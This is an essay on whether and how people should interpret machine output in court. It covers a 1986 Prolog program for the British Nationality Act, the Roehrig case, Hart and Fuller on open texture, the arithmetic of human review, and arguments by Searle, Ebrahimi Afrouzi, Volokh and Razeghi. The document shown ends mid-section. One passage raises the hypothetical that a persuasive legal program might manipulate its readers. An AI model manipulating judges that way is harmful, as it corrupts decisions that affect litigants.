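# Human interpretation of machine output as a safeguard for fairness and dependability in adjudication

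## Machine output in court and what it means for a person to interpret it

Adjudication means deciding a dispute or a person's legal position by applying law to facts. Courts, tribunals, arbitrators and government agencies all now use machines for some of this work, including searching documents, calculating sums, estimating risks, summarising evidence and drafting text. Many judges, scholars and lawmakers accept that a machine may handle the symbols and save time, provided that a person interprets its output before it is used to decide anyone's case.

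Some people who favor using AI tools in legal work also support the condition. Xavier Rodriguez, a federal trial judge in Texas, tried several AI tools on a large case of his own and recommends them to colleagues, but in *Judging AI* (Rodriguez, 2025) he does not want them to replace judicial decision-making. In *Legal interpretation and AI*, the legal scholars Janeček and Sartor (2026) also expect lawyers to gain from such tools, but would leave the final decision, and full responsibility for it, to a human lawyer.

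Symbol manipulation here means transforming words, numbers or formulas by formal or statistical operations, without regard to what they mean. Philosophers dispute whether enough of it could ever amount to understanding. Human interpretation means a person working out what a machine's output means for the case at hand, whether it is right, and whether to act on it. A person can easily do only part of this. For example, a clerk may know what a score of 8 out of 10 stands for but never ask whether the score is correct.

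### Three kinds of output

Some programs derive a conclusion from coded rules. People translate a statute into formal conditions, someone enters the facts, and the program works out what follows. The conclusion is right if the translation and the facts are right, so anyone checking it has to check both.

A risk score is a statistical estimate of the chance that a person will reoffend or miss a court date. Developers fit a formula to the records of past defendants, and the formula turns a new defendant's recorded features, such as age and previous convictions, into a number. If a well-calibrated tool gives a 30% risk of reoffending, about 30 in every 100 people with that score will reoffend. A judge cannot tell from the score whether a particular defendant will be one of them. Whether a 30% risk justifies keeping someone in jail is a question of law and values, and would remain one even if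 the score were perfectly accurate.

Generated text comes from a large language model (LLM), a system trained on text that answers by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Janeček and Sartor describe its competence as primarily linguistic, meaning that it continues a prompt in a statistically likely way. As a result, it can hallucinate, which means presenting false content, such as an invented court case, as fact. If a lawyer asks about a recent and highly technical statute that was missing from the training data, the answer may cite an authority that does not exist, because the model has learned that answers to legal questions usually cite authorities. Suppliers of legal tools try to prevent this with retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system finds relevant documents in a chosen collection and adds them to the prompt. This helps only if the search finds the right documents.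 Janeček and Sartor cite hallucination rates of 17% to 34% on benchmark legal questions, which Magesh and colleagues (2025) measured on tools older than today's models.

Generated text can also go wrong without inventing anything. Rodriguez had presided over a challenge to a Texas election law, with about 80 witnesses and more than 5,000 pages of trial transcript. After publishing his own ruling, he had a tool built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, draft an opinion on a single issue, a restriction on paid canvassing in the presence of mail-in ballots. Two or three of the draft's twelve pages were relevant. The rest discussed other provisions of the law and even parties the court had already dismissed. The draft applied the same legal test as the judge, strict scrutiny, which is the most demanding test of a law's constitutionality. But he suspected that it did so only because the plaintiffs,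 who favoured that test, had filed more briefs.

He then rewrote the prompt to ask only for facts, name the parties that mattered and list the points on which he needed evidence. The second draft gave specific and accurate examples, and he called the results impressive. Much of the improvement came from the judge's having already worked out which facts mattered to which legal theory, though current models are far stronger and would presumably need less steering.

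### One query through the British Nationality Act

Coded rules make it easiest to see where interpretation enters, because every step can be inspected. *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986) describes the classic example, a program built at Imperial College London to find out whether a statute could run as software. The British Nationality Act 1981 had just redefined who is a British citizen. Fariba Sadri, then a student, translated about 50 of its 73 pages into logic in July and August 1983, without expert legal help.

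The group worked in Prolog, a programming language in which each rule has one conclusion and a list of conditions: A holds if B and C hold. To establish A, the program works backwards. It tries to establish B and then C, using further rules, stored facts, calculation or questions to the user. In plain words, the program's rule for section 1(1) of the Act, on citizenship by birth, is this:

A person born in the United Kingdom on or after 1 January 1983, when the Act took effect, becomes a British citizen at birth if at least one parent is then a British citizen or settled in the United Kingdom.

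The paper prints a consultation on whether a boy named Peter was a British citizen on 16 January 1984. The user enters that Peter was born in the United Kingdom on 3 May 1983, that he is alive, and that his father is William. Peter's place and date of birth satisfy the first two conditions of section 1(1), so the program next tries to prove that William was a British citizen on the day Peter was born. William was born in 1952, too early for section 1(1) to apply to him, so the program tries other routes and succeeds with section 11(1). Under that section, people became British citizens when the Act took effect if, just before then, they were citizens of the United Kingdom and Colonies and had the right of abode (the right to live in the country free of immigration control). The user confirms that William met both conditions and that Peter has never renounced his citizenship or been deprived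 of it. The program answers that Peter was a citizen under section 1(1), and on request it displays the chain of rules behind the answer.

Peter's case takes almost no judgment. If William were instead a foreign national, the citizenship branch would fail and the result would depend on whether he was "settled". Section 50(2) of the Act defines this term, and the program can apply the definition as a further rule. A settled person is ordinarily resident in the country and is free, under the immigration laws, of "any restriction on the period for which he may remain". But the Act does not define "ordinarily resident". The House of Lords gave the leading account in *Shah v Barnet* (1983), which looks for a lawful and voluntary residence that forms part of a person's regular life. Eventually the program reaches a term that has no coded definition, and it can only prompt the user to answer yes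 or no on whether the term applies.

The Court of Appeal's *Roehrig v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2024) shows how much interpretation that yes or no can require. Antoine Roehrig was born in the United Kingdom on 20 October 2000. His French mother had arrived in 1995 as a worker, under European Union law, and had lived there ever since. Nobody disputed these facts. She had no leaving date, but her right to stay lasted only while she met the conditions of EU law, for example by working. The court had to decide whether this restricted the *period* for which she could remain. Mr Roehrig's lawyers argued that a period means a length of time. The judges held that circumstances can limit a period just as dates can, so his mother was not settled and he had not become a citizen at birth.

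Other officials had read the same words differently. Until 2 October 2000, eighteen days before Mr Roehrig's birth, the Home Office had treated parents in his mother's position as settled. In 2017 the president of an immigration tribunal reasoned that the "immigration laws" did not apply to such parents, who therefore could never count as settled. The British Nationality (Regularisation of Past Practice) Act 2023 wrote the Home Office's old practice into law retrospectively. The Home Office's factsheet on the Act (2023) gives the dates for the United Kingdom mainland and Northern Ireland as 1 January 1983 to 1 October 2000, a period that ended less than three weeks before Mr Roehrig was born.

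When a user runs his case through the 1986 program, the result depends on how the user answers the question about restrictions. Either answer produces a valid derivation with a full explanation. COHUBICOL, a research project on computational law, points out in its 2022 assessment of the program that only courts and tribunals can settle authoritatively what a vague term means, and that a user's answer may differ from theirs. Sergot and colleagues would probably agree, since they chose the Act partly because it was too new to have any case law, and stressed that they had not tackled the much harder problem of simulating legal reasoning.

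Even the translation into logic required interpretation. Under section 1(2), a newborn found abandoned in the country counts as the child of a qualifying parent unless someone shows the contrary. Prolog, however, treats whatever it cannot prove as false. If the section is coded in the obvious way and both parents are unknown, the program cannot prove that either qualifies, so it treats both as unqualified and withholds citizenship, which defeats the section's purpose. The group noticed because they had that purpose in mind, and they rewrote the rule so that citizenship fails only when both parents are known and neither qualifies.

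### Open texture

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the standard account of why a word like "settled" can cause such trouble. In an article of 1958 he imagined a rule against taking a vehicle into a public park. It plainly covers cars. But what about bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or airplanes? General words, he argued, have a core of settled meaning and around it a "penumbra" of debatable cases. (The airplane is less fanciful than it looks. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, thinks that Hart almost certainly took the example from *McBoyle v. United States*, a case of 1931 about whether a stolen airplane was a "vehicle".)

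Hart (1961), in the chapter *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism* of *The Concept of Law*, called this property open texture, meaning that at some point the words of a rule leave a case unsettled. He traced it to two human limits. Lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of facts, so their aims are also partly undecided. For example, lawmakers who ban vehicles have chosen quiet over cars, but they have not decided whether quiet should also take priority over a child's use of an electric toy car, and someone must decide when that case arises. More rules reduce the difficulty but do not remove it, because rules about interpretation also consist of general words, and a rule cannot, as Hart wrote, "step forward to claim its own instances".

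Lawmakers sometimes leave the choice open on purpose. A rule, such as a speed limit, fixes the result in advance, while a standard, such as a duty to drive reasonably, requires a judgment in each case. Hart's example was the duty of care in negligence. Stopping, looking and listening at a crossing is normally a sensible precaution, but perhaps not for a driver whose passenger is bleeding to death.

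Hart took a position between formalism, the view that judges do or should decide by legal rules alone, and realism, the view that other considerations also influence them. Schauer explains that Hart aimed the park example at realists who, in Hart's view, had focused so much on hard appeals that they forgot how often the law is clear. If most cases resemble Peter's, machines applying coded rules could safely handle a great many of them, and people could save their effort for the penumbra.

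The American legal theorist Lon Fuller thought that even the core was less secure than this. In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, Fuller (1958) imagined local patriots who want to mount a working army truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, but it is far from obvious that the rule against vehicles forbids it. He also imagined a law against sleeping in railway stations. One man nods off upright at 3 a.m. while waiting for a delayed train. Another has laid out a blanket and pillow but is still awake when the police arrive. Only the first man slept, but Fuller would rather fine the second. He thought easy cases are easy because everyone sees the rule's purpose at once and need not stop to think about it.

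On Hart's view, a machine can apply the core of a rule by itself, provided that something or someone recognises when a case falls outside it. On Fuller's view, even this is not quite safe, because the truck fits the word perfectly and the wording gives no sign of a problem. The example of the abandoned infant somewhat supports Fuller, because the logic ran exactly as written and no borderline word caused the error. Only a reader who knew the purpose of the section could see that the result was absurd.

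Programmers can also settle open terms in advance. Janeček and Sartor use the park example to show that this moves the power to interpret from the officer at the gate to the engineer. If the system contains only the rule that vehicles are prohibited, the officer must decide whether a bicycle is a vehicle. If the engineer, without seeing any particular bicycle, adds a rule that bicycles are vehicles, the officer only has to report that she sees a bicycle. When little Tom arrives on the small bike he got for Christmas, an officer with only the first rule could let him in. With the second rule, she would need a way to grant an exception, which the engineer may not have built.

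An LLM has no such fixed definition. Janeček and Sartor put the park question to ChatGPT 5.2 Thinking. Its answer listed several purposes the rule might serve, described bicycles as often but not always included, and offered one reading for people who want to be safe and another for people who want the most likely intent. Much of this is what a competent lawyer would say. Experiments are needed to show how closely such answers match those of judges, but a list of defensible readings does not yet tell Tom whether he may ride into the park.

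### Seven tasks in judging

"Interpretation" is thus a loose name for several jobs, which a court may divide between people and machines in different ways:

1. Finding facts: deciding, on the evidence, what happened.
2. Choosing the law: identifying which rules and precedents govern those facts.
3. Fixing the meaning of open terms: saying whether this parent is "settled" or this bicycle a "vehicle".
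4. Weighing considerations: balancing, say, a defendant's liberty against the risk to others.
5. Giving reasons: explaining the result to the parties and to any court that reviews it.
6. Answering for the decision: taking responsibility for it, and facing appeal or criticism.
7. Checking the machine: finding out whether its output is right and bears on this case.

Mr Roehrig's case depended almost entirely on the meaning of open terms, since the parties agreed on the facts. A risk score contributes to the weighing of considerations. In his first prompt, Rodriguez asked the tool to find facts, choose the legal test, apply it and write up the reasons. Checking the machine is the only new task, and it is what people mostly mean when they call human review a safeguard.

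### When review helps

Supporters of human interpretation usually mention fairness and dependability together, but a decision can have one without the other. Procedural fairness concerns how someone decides a case: whether the person affected gets a hearing, an impartial decider and reasons. Dependability concerns how far decisions are correct, consistent and open to correction when wrong. Mr Roehrig had two days of argument before three judges and a judgment of 93 paragraphs. If a computer had refused him a passport without a hearing or reasons, the outcome would have been just as correct in law but much less fair to him.

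Two parts of dependability, consistency and correctness, can also conflict. For more than 17 years the Home Office applied one reading of "settled" to the children of EU workers. The practice was consistent but, on the Court of Appeal's interpretation, wrong, until Parliament retrospectively made it correct. A coded rule also treats like cases alike, so it repeats any mistake it contains in every case to which it applies.

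Whether a human check makes decisions more often correct is partly a matter of arithmetic. Take a yes-or-no decision in which the machine errs at rate *e*. A reviewer looks at every case, corrects a share *d* of the machine's errors, and spoils a share *f* of its right answers by overriding them. The error rate after review is

*e* × (1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*) × *f*

and this is lower than *e* only if *e* × *d* exceeds (1 − *e*) × *f*.

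Suppose the machine errs in 5% of cases, and the reviewer catches half of its errors but overturns 5% of its right answers. That sounds like a good reviewer. In 1,000 cases the machine makes 50 errors and the reviewer removes 25 of them. But there are also 950 right answers, and the reviewer spoils 47.5 of those on average. Errors rise from 5% to 7.25%. The same reviewer would do very well with a worse machine:

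| Machine's error rate | Machine errors per 1,000 cases | Errors removed | Errors added | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | 100 | 40 | 140 |
| 10% | 100 | 50 | 45 | 95 |
| 5% | 50 | 25 | 47.5 | 72.5 |
| 1% | 10 | 5 | 49.5 | 54.5 |

The reviewer in the example is ten times as likely to override a wrong answer as a right one, so review does harm when the machine's error rate is below one in eleven. A machine that errs in 5% of cases gives 19 right answers for every wrong one, so a reviewer must be more than 19 times as likely to override a wrong answer as a right one to do more good than harm. As machines improve, reviewers must therefore get better at telling wrong answers from right ones just to avoid making things worse.

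Reviewers can also fail by doing too little. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other information should have led one to question it. It lowers *d* in the formula, and for a reviewer who signs everything, both *d* and *f* are zero. Such a reviewer does not change the error rate, but outsiders may see the signature and believe that somebody has checked the output.

Selective review gives better results. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 cases can be identified as doubtful, and that they contain 30 of the machine's 50 errors. If the same reviewer looks only at those 100, she corrects 15 errors and makes 3.5 right answers wrong, so the total number of errors falls from 50 to 38.5. This arithmetic supports Hart's division of labour, in which the machine decides the core cases and a person decides those in the penumbra. The benefit depends on how well the cases are sorted,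 and Fuller's truck would probably have been wrongly left to the machine.

The formula treats all errors as equally bad, though people rarely see jailing a harmless person and releasing a dangerous one that way. It also assumes that each case has a right answer against which to score both the machine and the reviewer. Peter's case has one, but Mr Roehrig's had at least three possible answers until the courts chose, and during those years nobody could have known the machine's error rate.

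## The argument that judging needs someone who understands reasons

Some philosophers and lawyers think that a person should decide cases even if a machine would never err. They argue that a judgment has to rest on reasons, and that a machine's output does not, however accurate it is. If they are right, human interpretation has a value beyond the errors it removes, and the case for it will hold however much machines improve.

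### The Chinese Room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle made the best-known argument that manipulating symbols falls short of understanding. Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with an English rulebook for handling Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He matches the characters by their shapes, follows the rulebook and passes back answers as good as a native speaker's, without understanding any of the Chinese. Searle argued that a computer running a program does no more than this, and that running a program therefore cannot by itself amount to understanding.

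A common reply to Searle is that the man is only one component, and the whole system of man, rulebook and notes understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head, so that he contained the whole system, and still not understand a word. Defenders of the reply think that the man could carry out a process that understands Chinese without understanding it himself. Philosophers have not settled the dispute, which makes it a weak basis for a rule about courts.

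Catanzaro nevertheless builds on it in *The Dead Law Theory* (2026). Judges now ask ChatGPT what statutes mean, and most scholars respond by asking how reliable the answers are. He thinks this misses the point because syntax cannot produce meaning, so legal interpretation by computer is a category error that better technology will not fix. His main target is originalism, the theory that a legal text keeps the meaning it had when lawmakers adopted it. He argues that if meaning is a fact about past usage, originalists have no good reason to refuse a program that measures past usage. They have already moved from dictionaries to searchable collections of old texts, and generative models are the next step.

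In *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism*, Kieffaber (2026) reasons in a similar way to Catanzaro but reaches the opposite conclusion. He addresses textualists, who want judges to apply the words of a statute rather than the aims behind it. In his hypothetical, a republic founded in 2030 has human legislators and a state-run model, Judge.AI, which applies their laws to the facts and can give advisory opinions beforehand. By then, AI reads legal texts far better than the median federal judge. Kieffaber argues that anyone who really is a textualist must welcome Judge.AI, whereas Catanzaro treats the machine judge as a reason to give up the theory. Both arguments need the premise that, on such theories, interpreting a law only means identifying how its words are used. Hart's penumbra, the range of borderline cases in a word's meaning, is a difficulty for that premise, since usage alone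 does not settle whether a ban on vehicles in a park covers a child's bicycle.

Catanzaro also warns that AI-written text is filling the training data for later models. He expects those models to degrade and to lose marginal claims first, including claims on which life and liberty depend. This worry about reliability is in some tension with his view that reliability is beside the point.

### The Martian and the syntax monster

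Amin Ebrahimi Afrouzi, of Yale Law School, thinks the case against machine judges does not need Searle. In *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* (2024), he is willing to assume that machines understand every word they produce and never make a mistake. He objects instead to the basis on which they decide.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of a stance, meaning a strategy for predicting what something will do. Someone taking the physical stance predicts from the arrangement of matter and the laws of physics. Dennett imagined Martians so good at physics that they could predict the Dow Jones closing figure by tracking particles, where people see brokers and bids. Ebrahimi Afrouzi adds a "syntactical stance", which means predicting future texts from statistical patterns in existing ones. The predictor might give extra weight to a particular author's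 earlier writings or to the kind of document.

He then imagines two worlds where such predictors decide court cases. In one, a Martian calculates from physics what ink would have appeared on the page if a human judge had presided. In the other, a "syntax monster" calculates the same page from the parties' briefs and other texts. Both always match the human judge word for word. Each rules that Tom should pay Chris ten shillings, and Tom asks on what grounds.

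The Martian can only reply that physical forces and particles were arranged so that, if humans had been judging, the court's printer would have produced a judgment to this effect, and the monster that certain patterns of letters occur with a certain regularity in certain texts. Both replies may be true, and they explain why those words appeared, but they give Tom no reason why he ought to pay. Ebrahimi Afrouzi thinks Tom could reasonably leave with a chuckle. A human judge who could say only that she had missed her lunch would also give him no reason to pay.

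The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. In any desirable legal system, a judge must decide on a basis that is at least the right kind of thing to justify the ruling, such as a rule, a precedent or a value.
2. AI that works from data decides on the basis of correlations, or at best causal inferences, however advanced it becomes.
3. Correlations and causes can predict or explain a ruling, but they are not even attempts to justify it.
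4. Such a system therefore cannot judge as a desirable legal system requires, even if its rulings are identical to a good judge's.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi's first premise requires very little, because the basis does not have to be a good one. A judge who mechanically applies a pointless rule meets the requirement, since "there is a rule" is at least an attempt at justification, and Ebrahimi Afrouzi thinks even a tyrant's whim would meet it. The premise also applies only where grounds matter. The monster could replace an economist who forecasts markets, since the economist works from correlations too. It could also predict a critic's review of a new novel, and a newspaper could print the prediction instead of the review.

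The second premise limits the argument's scope. The argument does not obviously cover the 1986 nationality program, whose answer about Peter depended on a coded version of section 1(1). Yet Ebrahimi Afrouzi believes that his argument also gives lawyers grounds to challenge automated payment orders, which judges in some countries copy from software into their judgments. If the software only applies coded rules, he needs a further argument to support that challenge.

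### Objections about law, traffic lights and juries

One could object that the argument depends on a particular theory of law. Legal positivists hold that a law can be valid without being morally justified, and the legal scholar Joshua Davis has argued that if they are right, machines would be as fit to judge as people. Ebrahimi Afrouzi replies that his argument relies on a legal requirement, not a moral one. Most legal systems require decisions to rest on proper grounds, and appeal courts often send cases back because the grounds were wrong. He accepts that a legal system could lack this requirement but thinks it would be worse.

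Ebrahimi Afrouzi also considers whether better training would solve the problem. His example is a program that flags hate speech by predicting what a human moderator would flag. Aparna Balagopalan and colleagues found in 2023 that such programs do better when trained on people's judgments about whether a post breaks a rule than on descriptive labels, which record whether people think the post has the feature the rule prohibits. People were more lenient when judging whether a post broke the rule, so a court that trains a system on descriptive labels may get one that is harsher than the people it imitates. In Ebrahimi Afrouzi's view, however, the improved program only predicts more accurately and still has no grounds for its decisions.

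Traffic lights and breathalysers seem to be counterexamples, because people obey them without expecting them to have reasons. He answers that the law, not the traffic light, requires drivers to stop when the light is red. A risk score could similarly give the judge an estimate to which she then applies the law.

This answer also gives legislatures a way around his argument. Suppose a statute required debtors to pay whatever sum a certain program printed. The court could cite the statute as its grounds, and the program would supply a condition, just as the red light does. US federal judges already do something a little similar. When a case depends on unsettled state law, they try to predict what the state's highest court would hold, because the law requires it. Ebrahimi Afrouzi could fairly reply that the debt statute would be a bad one, because Tom's dispute is about what he already owed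 Chris, whereas a driver at a red light has no such dispute. But his objection would then be about which institutions are worth having, rather than what a machine can never do.

Juries trouble him more, because jurors deliberate in secret, give no reasons and may vote the same way on different grounds. He considers three possible replies. Perhaps jurors only find facts, which need no normative basis. Perhaps each vote has a basis even though the verdict as a whole has none, and the law can treat the group as if it had one. Or perhaps a judge who rationalises a verdict afterwards is at least rationalising votes that people cast for reasons. He is not sure that any of these works, and he may have to limit his argument to trials without juries. If he relies on the distinction between fact and law, he also has to accept AI jurors, which he says may not be a terrible outcome.

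Finally, he rejects the idea that slow and expensive courts leave no alternative to machines. He argues that courts are slow because governments underfund them, and governments could choose otherwise. The hard question, in his view, is how much people value having normative grounds for decisions. This position is more modest than his claim that AI is by its nature incapable of valid legal decisions. If the value of such grounds can be weighed against delay and expense, a litigant who has waited years for a hearing might reasonably choose a faster decision without them.

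### Volokh's case for judging the opinion

Volokh (2019) takes the opposing view in *Chief Justice Robots*, proposing that people evaluate a legal program by what it produces and ignore how it works. If a computer diagnoses illnesses reliably, he reasons, patients should use it, whether or not anyone calls it intelligent. Volokh, a law professor at UCLA, wrote before today's language models existed, and he allowed that a program able to write a persuasive legal argument might never exist.

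Volokh's test takes its name from John Henry, the railway worker of American folklore who raced a steam drill. A program competes against, say, ten average performers on ten tasks. A panel of ten experts marks the work without knowing who did it, and the program passes if it does at least as well as the average performer. Volokh explains that it does not have to match the best performers, because the people it would replace are mostly not the best. An AI candidate for the Supreme Court would have to compete with experienced appellate judges.

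Volokh argues that clients should use a program that writes briefs if it persuades a panel of retired judges as often as human lawyers do. A judge could use the same program in place of a staff attorney, the career clerk who drafts opinions for judges to edit. With one addition, the program could also recommend a result. It would write the most persuasive opinion it can, *M*(*r*), for each possible result *r*, estimate how persuasive each opinion would be, *P*(*M*(*r*)), and recommend the result with the highest score.

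If judges found that they almost never had to revise these drafts, Volokh would promote the program to judge. Law firms do something similar when a partner checks every draft from a new associate, then later makes one general decision to trust the associate and stops checking each draft. Volokh thinks most American courts would need a constitutional amendment first, and that arbitration between consenting businesses would be a good place to experiment.

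Volokh uses persuasion rather than correctness as the criterion because people disagree about what is correct, and a single observer may find several results defensible. The panel must believe that the result is right, not just admire the argument's craft. If this happens in case after case, he thinks the panel cannot sensibly say that the program is bad at judging. Fact-finding needs a different test, using recorded testimony from cases in which the organisers know the truth, perhaps because irrefutable evidence emerged later.

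Volokh answers several objections. A persuasive program might manipulate its readers, but retired judges have spent decades resisting skilled advocates. A program might be prejudiced, but human judges may favour friends, campaign donors and good-looking people. Because a program has no character or oath for anyone to trust, it would have to justify every ruling in writing. Human judges often rule in a single line, and Volokh thinks the written justifications could eventually make machine rulings more credible than human ones. On sincerity, he requires only that the program give reasons that support its result, not that it explain why it reached that result. He worries more about hackers and about litigants who exploit glitches.

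The test can miss rare failures if it uses few cases. If a program writes a disastrous opinion in 2% of cases, ten test cases have an 82% chance of including no such opinion (0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82). It takes about 150 cases to have a 95% chance of seeing one. A short test would probably leave out a case like Fuller's army truck. Volokh could reply that organisers can add cases, and that hardly anyone tests human judges like this before appointing them.

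Persuasive text can also come from a process that has little to do with law. *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) disputes the use of LLMs in judges' chambers partly on this ground, arguing that supporters who cite the persuasiveness of the outputs rely on faulty premises about both LLMs and judging. *What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (Demichelis, 2024) describes how an image-recognition system can come to equate snowy landscapes with wolves because every wolf in its training photographs stood in snow. The system would pass any test made up of similar photographs, so exposing the error would require showing it a wolf on grass or a husky in snow. A court could test an LLM in the same way by changing a legally irrelevant detail of a case and checking whether the ruling changes. Volokh's panels could easily include such pairs of cases.

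Ebrahimi Afrouzi would object even to a program that passed. There may be good reasons for a ruling that nobody made for those reasons, and onlookers could write a fine justification for anything the Martian decides. The best argument that this difference should matter to Tom concerns cases with no right result in advance, where several results are defensible. The loser then has to accept one of them because a defensible process chose it, and Ebrahimi Afrouzi thinks that weighing reasons is such a process but following correlations is not.

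Mr Roehrig's case fits this description fairly well. A good lawyer could have written a persuasive opinion for each of the three readings of "settled". Volokh's program would have picked the reading most likely to persuade. That choice would not be arbitrary, since the program would be predicting how experienced judges would react, and they respond to reasons. But nobody would have thought about Mr Roehrig's case, because those judges would have been thinking about other cases.

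### Human causes and human reasons

The weakest step in Ebrahimi Afrouzi's argument is the second premise, that such a system bases all its decisions on correlations. A scientist with enough knowledge could describe a human judge's ruling entirely in terms of neurons, but people would still say the judge ruled against a man because he had broken a contract. If a causal description of the judge is compatible with her having reasons, a statistical description of the machine might be compatible with its having reasons too.

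One of his two replies is that the objection proves too much, because if neither people nor machines decide for reasons, human courts are no better and machines are no safer. This is a fair reply to a critic who denies that people have reasons, but it does not answer one who says that people plainly do have reasons, and that an underlying mechanism therefore cannot rule them out.

His other reply is that the comparison confuses levels. Neurons correspond to the electric currents in a computer, while statistical processing is a higher-level activity whose human counterpart is conscious reasoning. At this level, he argues, the judge has normative grounds and the machine has only correlations. He adds that an algorithm reduces to the electronics that run it, whereas mental phenomena are widely agreed not to reduce to the brain processes beneath them. Philosophers disagree about this more than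 he suggests. He also says that his argument assumes nothing about how human brains work, which is hard to reconcile with his reliance on a claim about what brain processes can explain.

The more serious difficulty is that "correlation" may not be the highest level at which anyone can truthfully describe the machine. A language model trained only to predict text might complete "37 × 48 =" with the correct answer, 1776, because that number is very common in American texts, or because it has learned a procedure for multiplication, which is the best way to predict the answers to sums in general. The training goal is the same in both cases, so it does not show which happened. Similarly, a model trained to predict judicial opinions might rely on the style of the briefs, or it might have developed an internal representation of the rule, on which its answer depends. Evolution likewise shaped people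 through reproductive success, but few parents feed their children in order to spread their genes.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi stipulates that the syntax monster has only patterns to work with, so the thought experiment cannot settle what goes on inside an actual model, which is an empirical question. The model's written reasons are not enough to answer it, and the legal scholar Eric Posner doubts that they are its real reasons.

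His concessions create a further problem. He allows that machines may one day understand language, be conscious and even reason about morality, and he locates the grounds of human judgments in conscious reasoning. A conscious machine that understood the rule about contracts and reasoned from it that Tom should pay would seem to have everything he attributes to the human judge. He would have to insist that its reasoning did not decide the case. That could be true of a particular machine, and it is true of some human judges. He admits this about judges, but thinks that people can only suspect it of them, while they can be certain of it with machines. If the second premise is open to doubt, people can't be certain of it with machines either, and the difference between machines and judges becomes a matter of evidence.

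If a court today adopts a machine's ruling without examining it, the court cannot honestly tell Tom why he must pay, because nobody there knows. The argument supports this limited claim, but it does not prove that no machine could ever judge.

### Outputs as candidate readings

Razeghi (2026), in *Human–AI Co-Interpretation for Responsible AI*, draws on hermeneutics, the philosophical study of interpretation, to propose a way to use machines within this limit. He treats a language model's output as a candidate reading that has no authority until a person takes it up in their own judgment, a step he calls appropriation. According to the tradition he draws on, people always bring assumptions to a text, which the text may correct. They understand each part in light of the whole and revise their view of the whole as they read the parts.

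Working with a model becomes a loop. A person asks a question shaped by her own assumptions. The model responds within the limits of its training data, instructions and any retrieved documents. She evaluates the response, revises it, places it in context and perhaps asks another question. Razeghi defines "understanding" as something only people have, so his account is not independent evidence that machines lack it. He is more interested in what makes the exchange responsible.

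The main danger, which he calls "interpretive misplacement", is that people treat fluent output as the settled meaning of a text although nobody has stated the sources, scope and values behind it, presented the rival readings or made the supporting passages traceable. The output may contain no factual error. A model could have said accurately that a "period" is a length of time, and a hurried official might have taken this as the answer to Mr Roehrig's case when it was only his lawyers' side of the argument. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) describes a similar danger, in which one confident answer sidelines the readings that the parties are disputing and presents a value judgment as a fact about language.

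As practical remedies, Razeghi suggests stating the jurisdiction and permitted sources at the start, asking for labelled rival readings side by side, having the model raise questions about its own answer, and linking each claim to a passage. Current models can do most of this. Appropriation is harder, because no screen layout can ensure that a judge has thought about the alternatives. Razeghi's paper is conceptual and reports no experiment on whether judges who see rival readings decide better.

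Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, has drawn a similar line. In a dispute over whether a trampoline counts as "landscaping", he used ChatGPT to explore the word's ordinary meaning. Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT replace judges* reports that he thinks models may help show how people use words, since they learn from millions of real texts, but that he does not want judges to ask them for the answer to the case. On Ebrahimi Afrouzi's account this is about right, because how people use a word is a factual matter for which correlations are suitable evidence, while the ruling must rest on something other than correlations.

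### What a signature adds

Suppose a model drafts the judgment against Tom and a human judge signs it. If she has not read it, her only reason for signing is that the program is usually right, and Tom is hardly better off than he was with the syntax monster. Her signature may still make the document legally effective. *The Death of the Legal Author* (2026) argues that a human editor cannot lend her intention to a text she did not write, but that output from an LLM can still count as law if its function is legal. A judgment could therefore bind Tom even if it was not based on anyone's reasons.

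Ebrahimi Afrouzi thinks only sincere review *de novo*, in which a judge considers the whole matter afresh, might supply what is missing. But such review would make the machine's decision redundant. Courts could not save work by reviewing only the cases that people appeal, because every losing party could appeal on the ground that the original decision had no rationale.

This is more than his own premises require. They require that the ruling rest on a normative ground, and a ruling is something the judge does, not a piece of text. If she reads the draft, sees that Tom broke his contract and orders him to pay for that reason, her ruling has a normative ground, however the draft was produced. Judges often adopt arguments from barristers, who are paid to make them, without asking whether the barristers are sincere.

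However, a judge's agreement with one draft is weak evidence that she has a reason for her decision, because she might have agreed just as readily with a draft in Tom's favour. One of Volokh's suggestions would help. Before he argues for machine judges, he suggests that a judge could ask for a separate opinion for each possible outcome, read them all and adopt the one that persuades her. She would then be choosing between candidate readings, much as Razeghi recommends, without having to write anything from scratch.

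Even so, an argument or fact missing from every draft will probably be missing from the judge's ruling. Rodriguez could spot the irrelevant material in his tool's first draft because he had already decided the case. A judge who read the draft before deciding would need to know the record fairly well to notice such material, and omissions are even harder to spot.

Under a reasonable standard, before signing the order, the judge could state the ground of the ruling without looking at the draft and explain why the loser's best argument fails, and she would change the result if the ground turned out to be false. The last condition matters most, because if she would let the order stand even after learning that Tom had never signed the contract, the contract was not her reason for it.

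Meeting this standard might take minutes for an undisputed debt. For an open term such as "settled", it would take nearly as long as deciding without the machine, because most of the work is thinking. The machine would still save time on searching and drafting, but it would also give a busy judge a finished justification, and Ebrahimi Afrouzi fears that many judges would simply affirm it.

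## The argument that a fair decision needs a person who answers for it

Suppose a machine understood contract law and ordered Tom to pay Chris because Tom had broken his contract. Many lawyers would still object, however well the machine reasoned, because they care about who decides and what the decider owes the loser.

### Easy problems and a hard one

Avery (2026), in *Introducing the "Hard" Problem of Artificial Legal Intelligence*, borrows a distinction that the philosopher David Chalmers drew about consciousness. The "easy" problems of AI in law are those whose solutions people can imagine, even if the work is slow and expensive. For example, lawmakers could make an opaque system more transparent by requiring logs, audits and disclosure. Avery also counts bias as easy because people can say what success would require, but hesitates because different kinds of fairness conflict. If developers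 adjust a risk score so that false alarms are equally common in two groups, a high score may no longer indicate the same risk for both.

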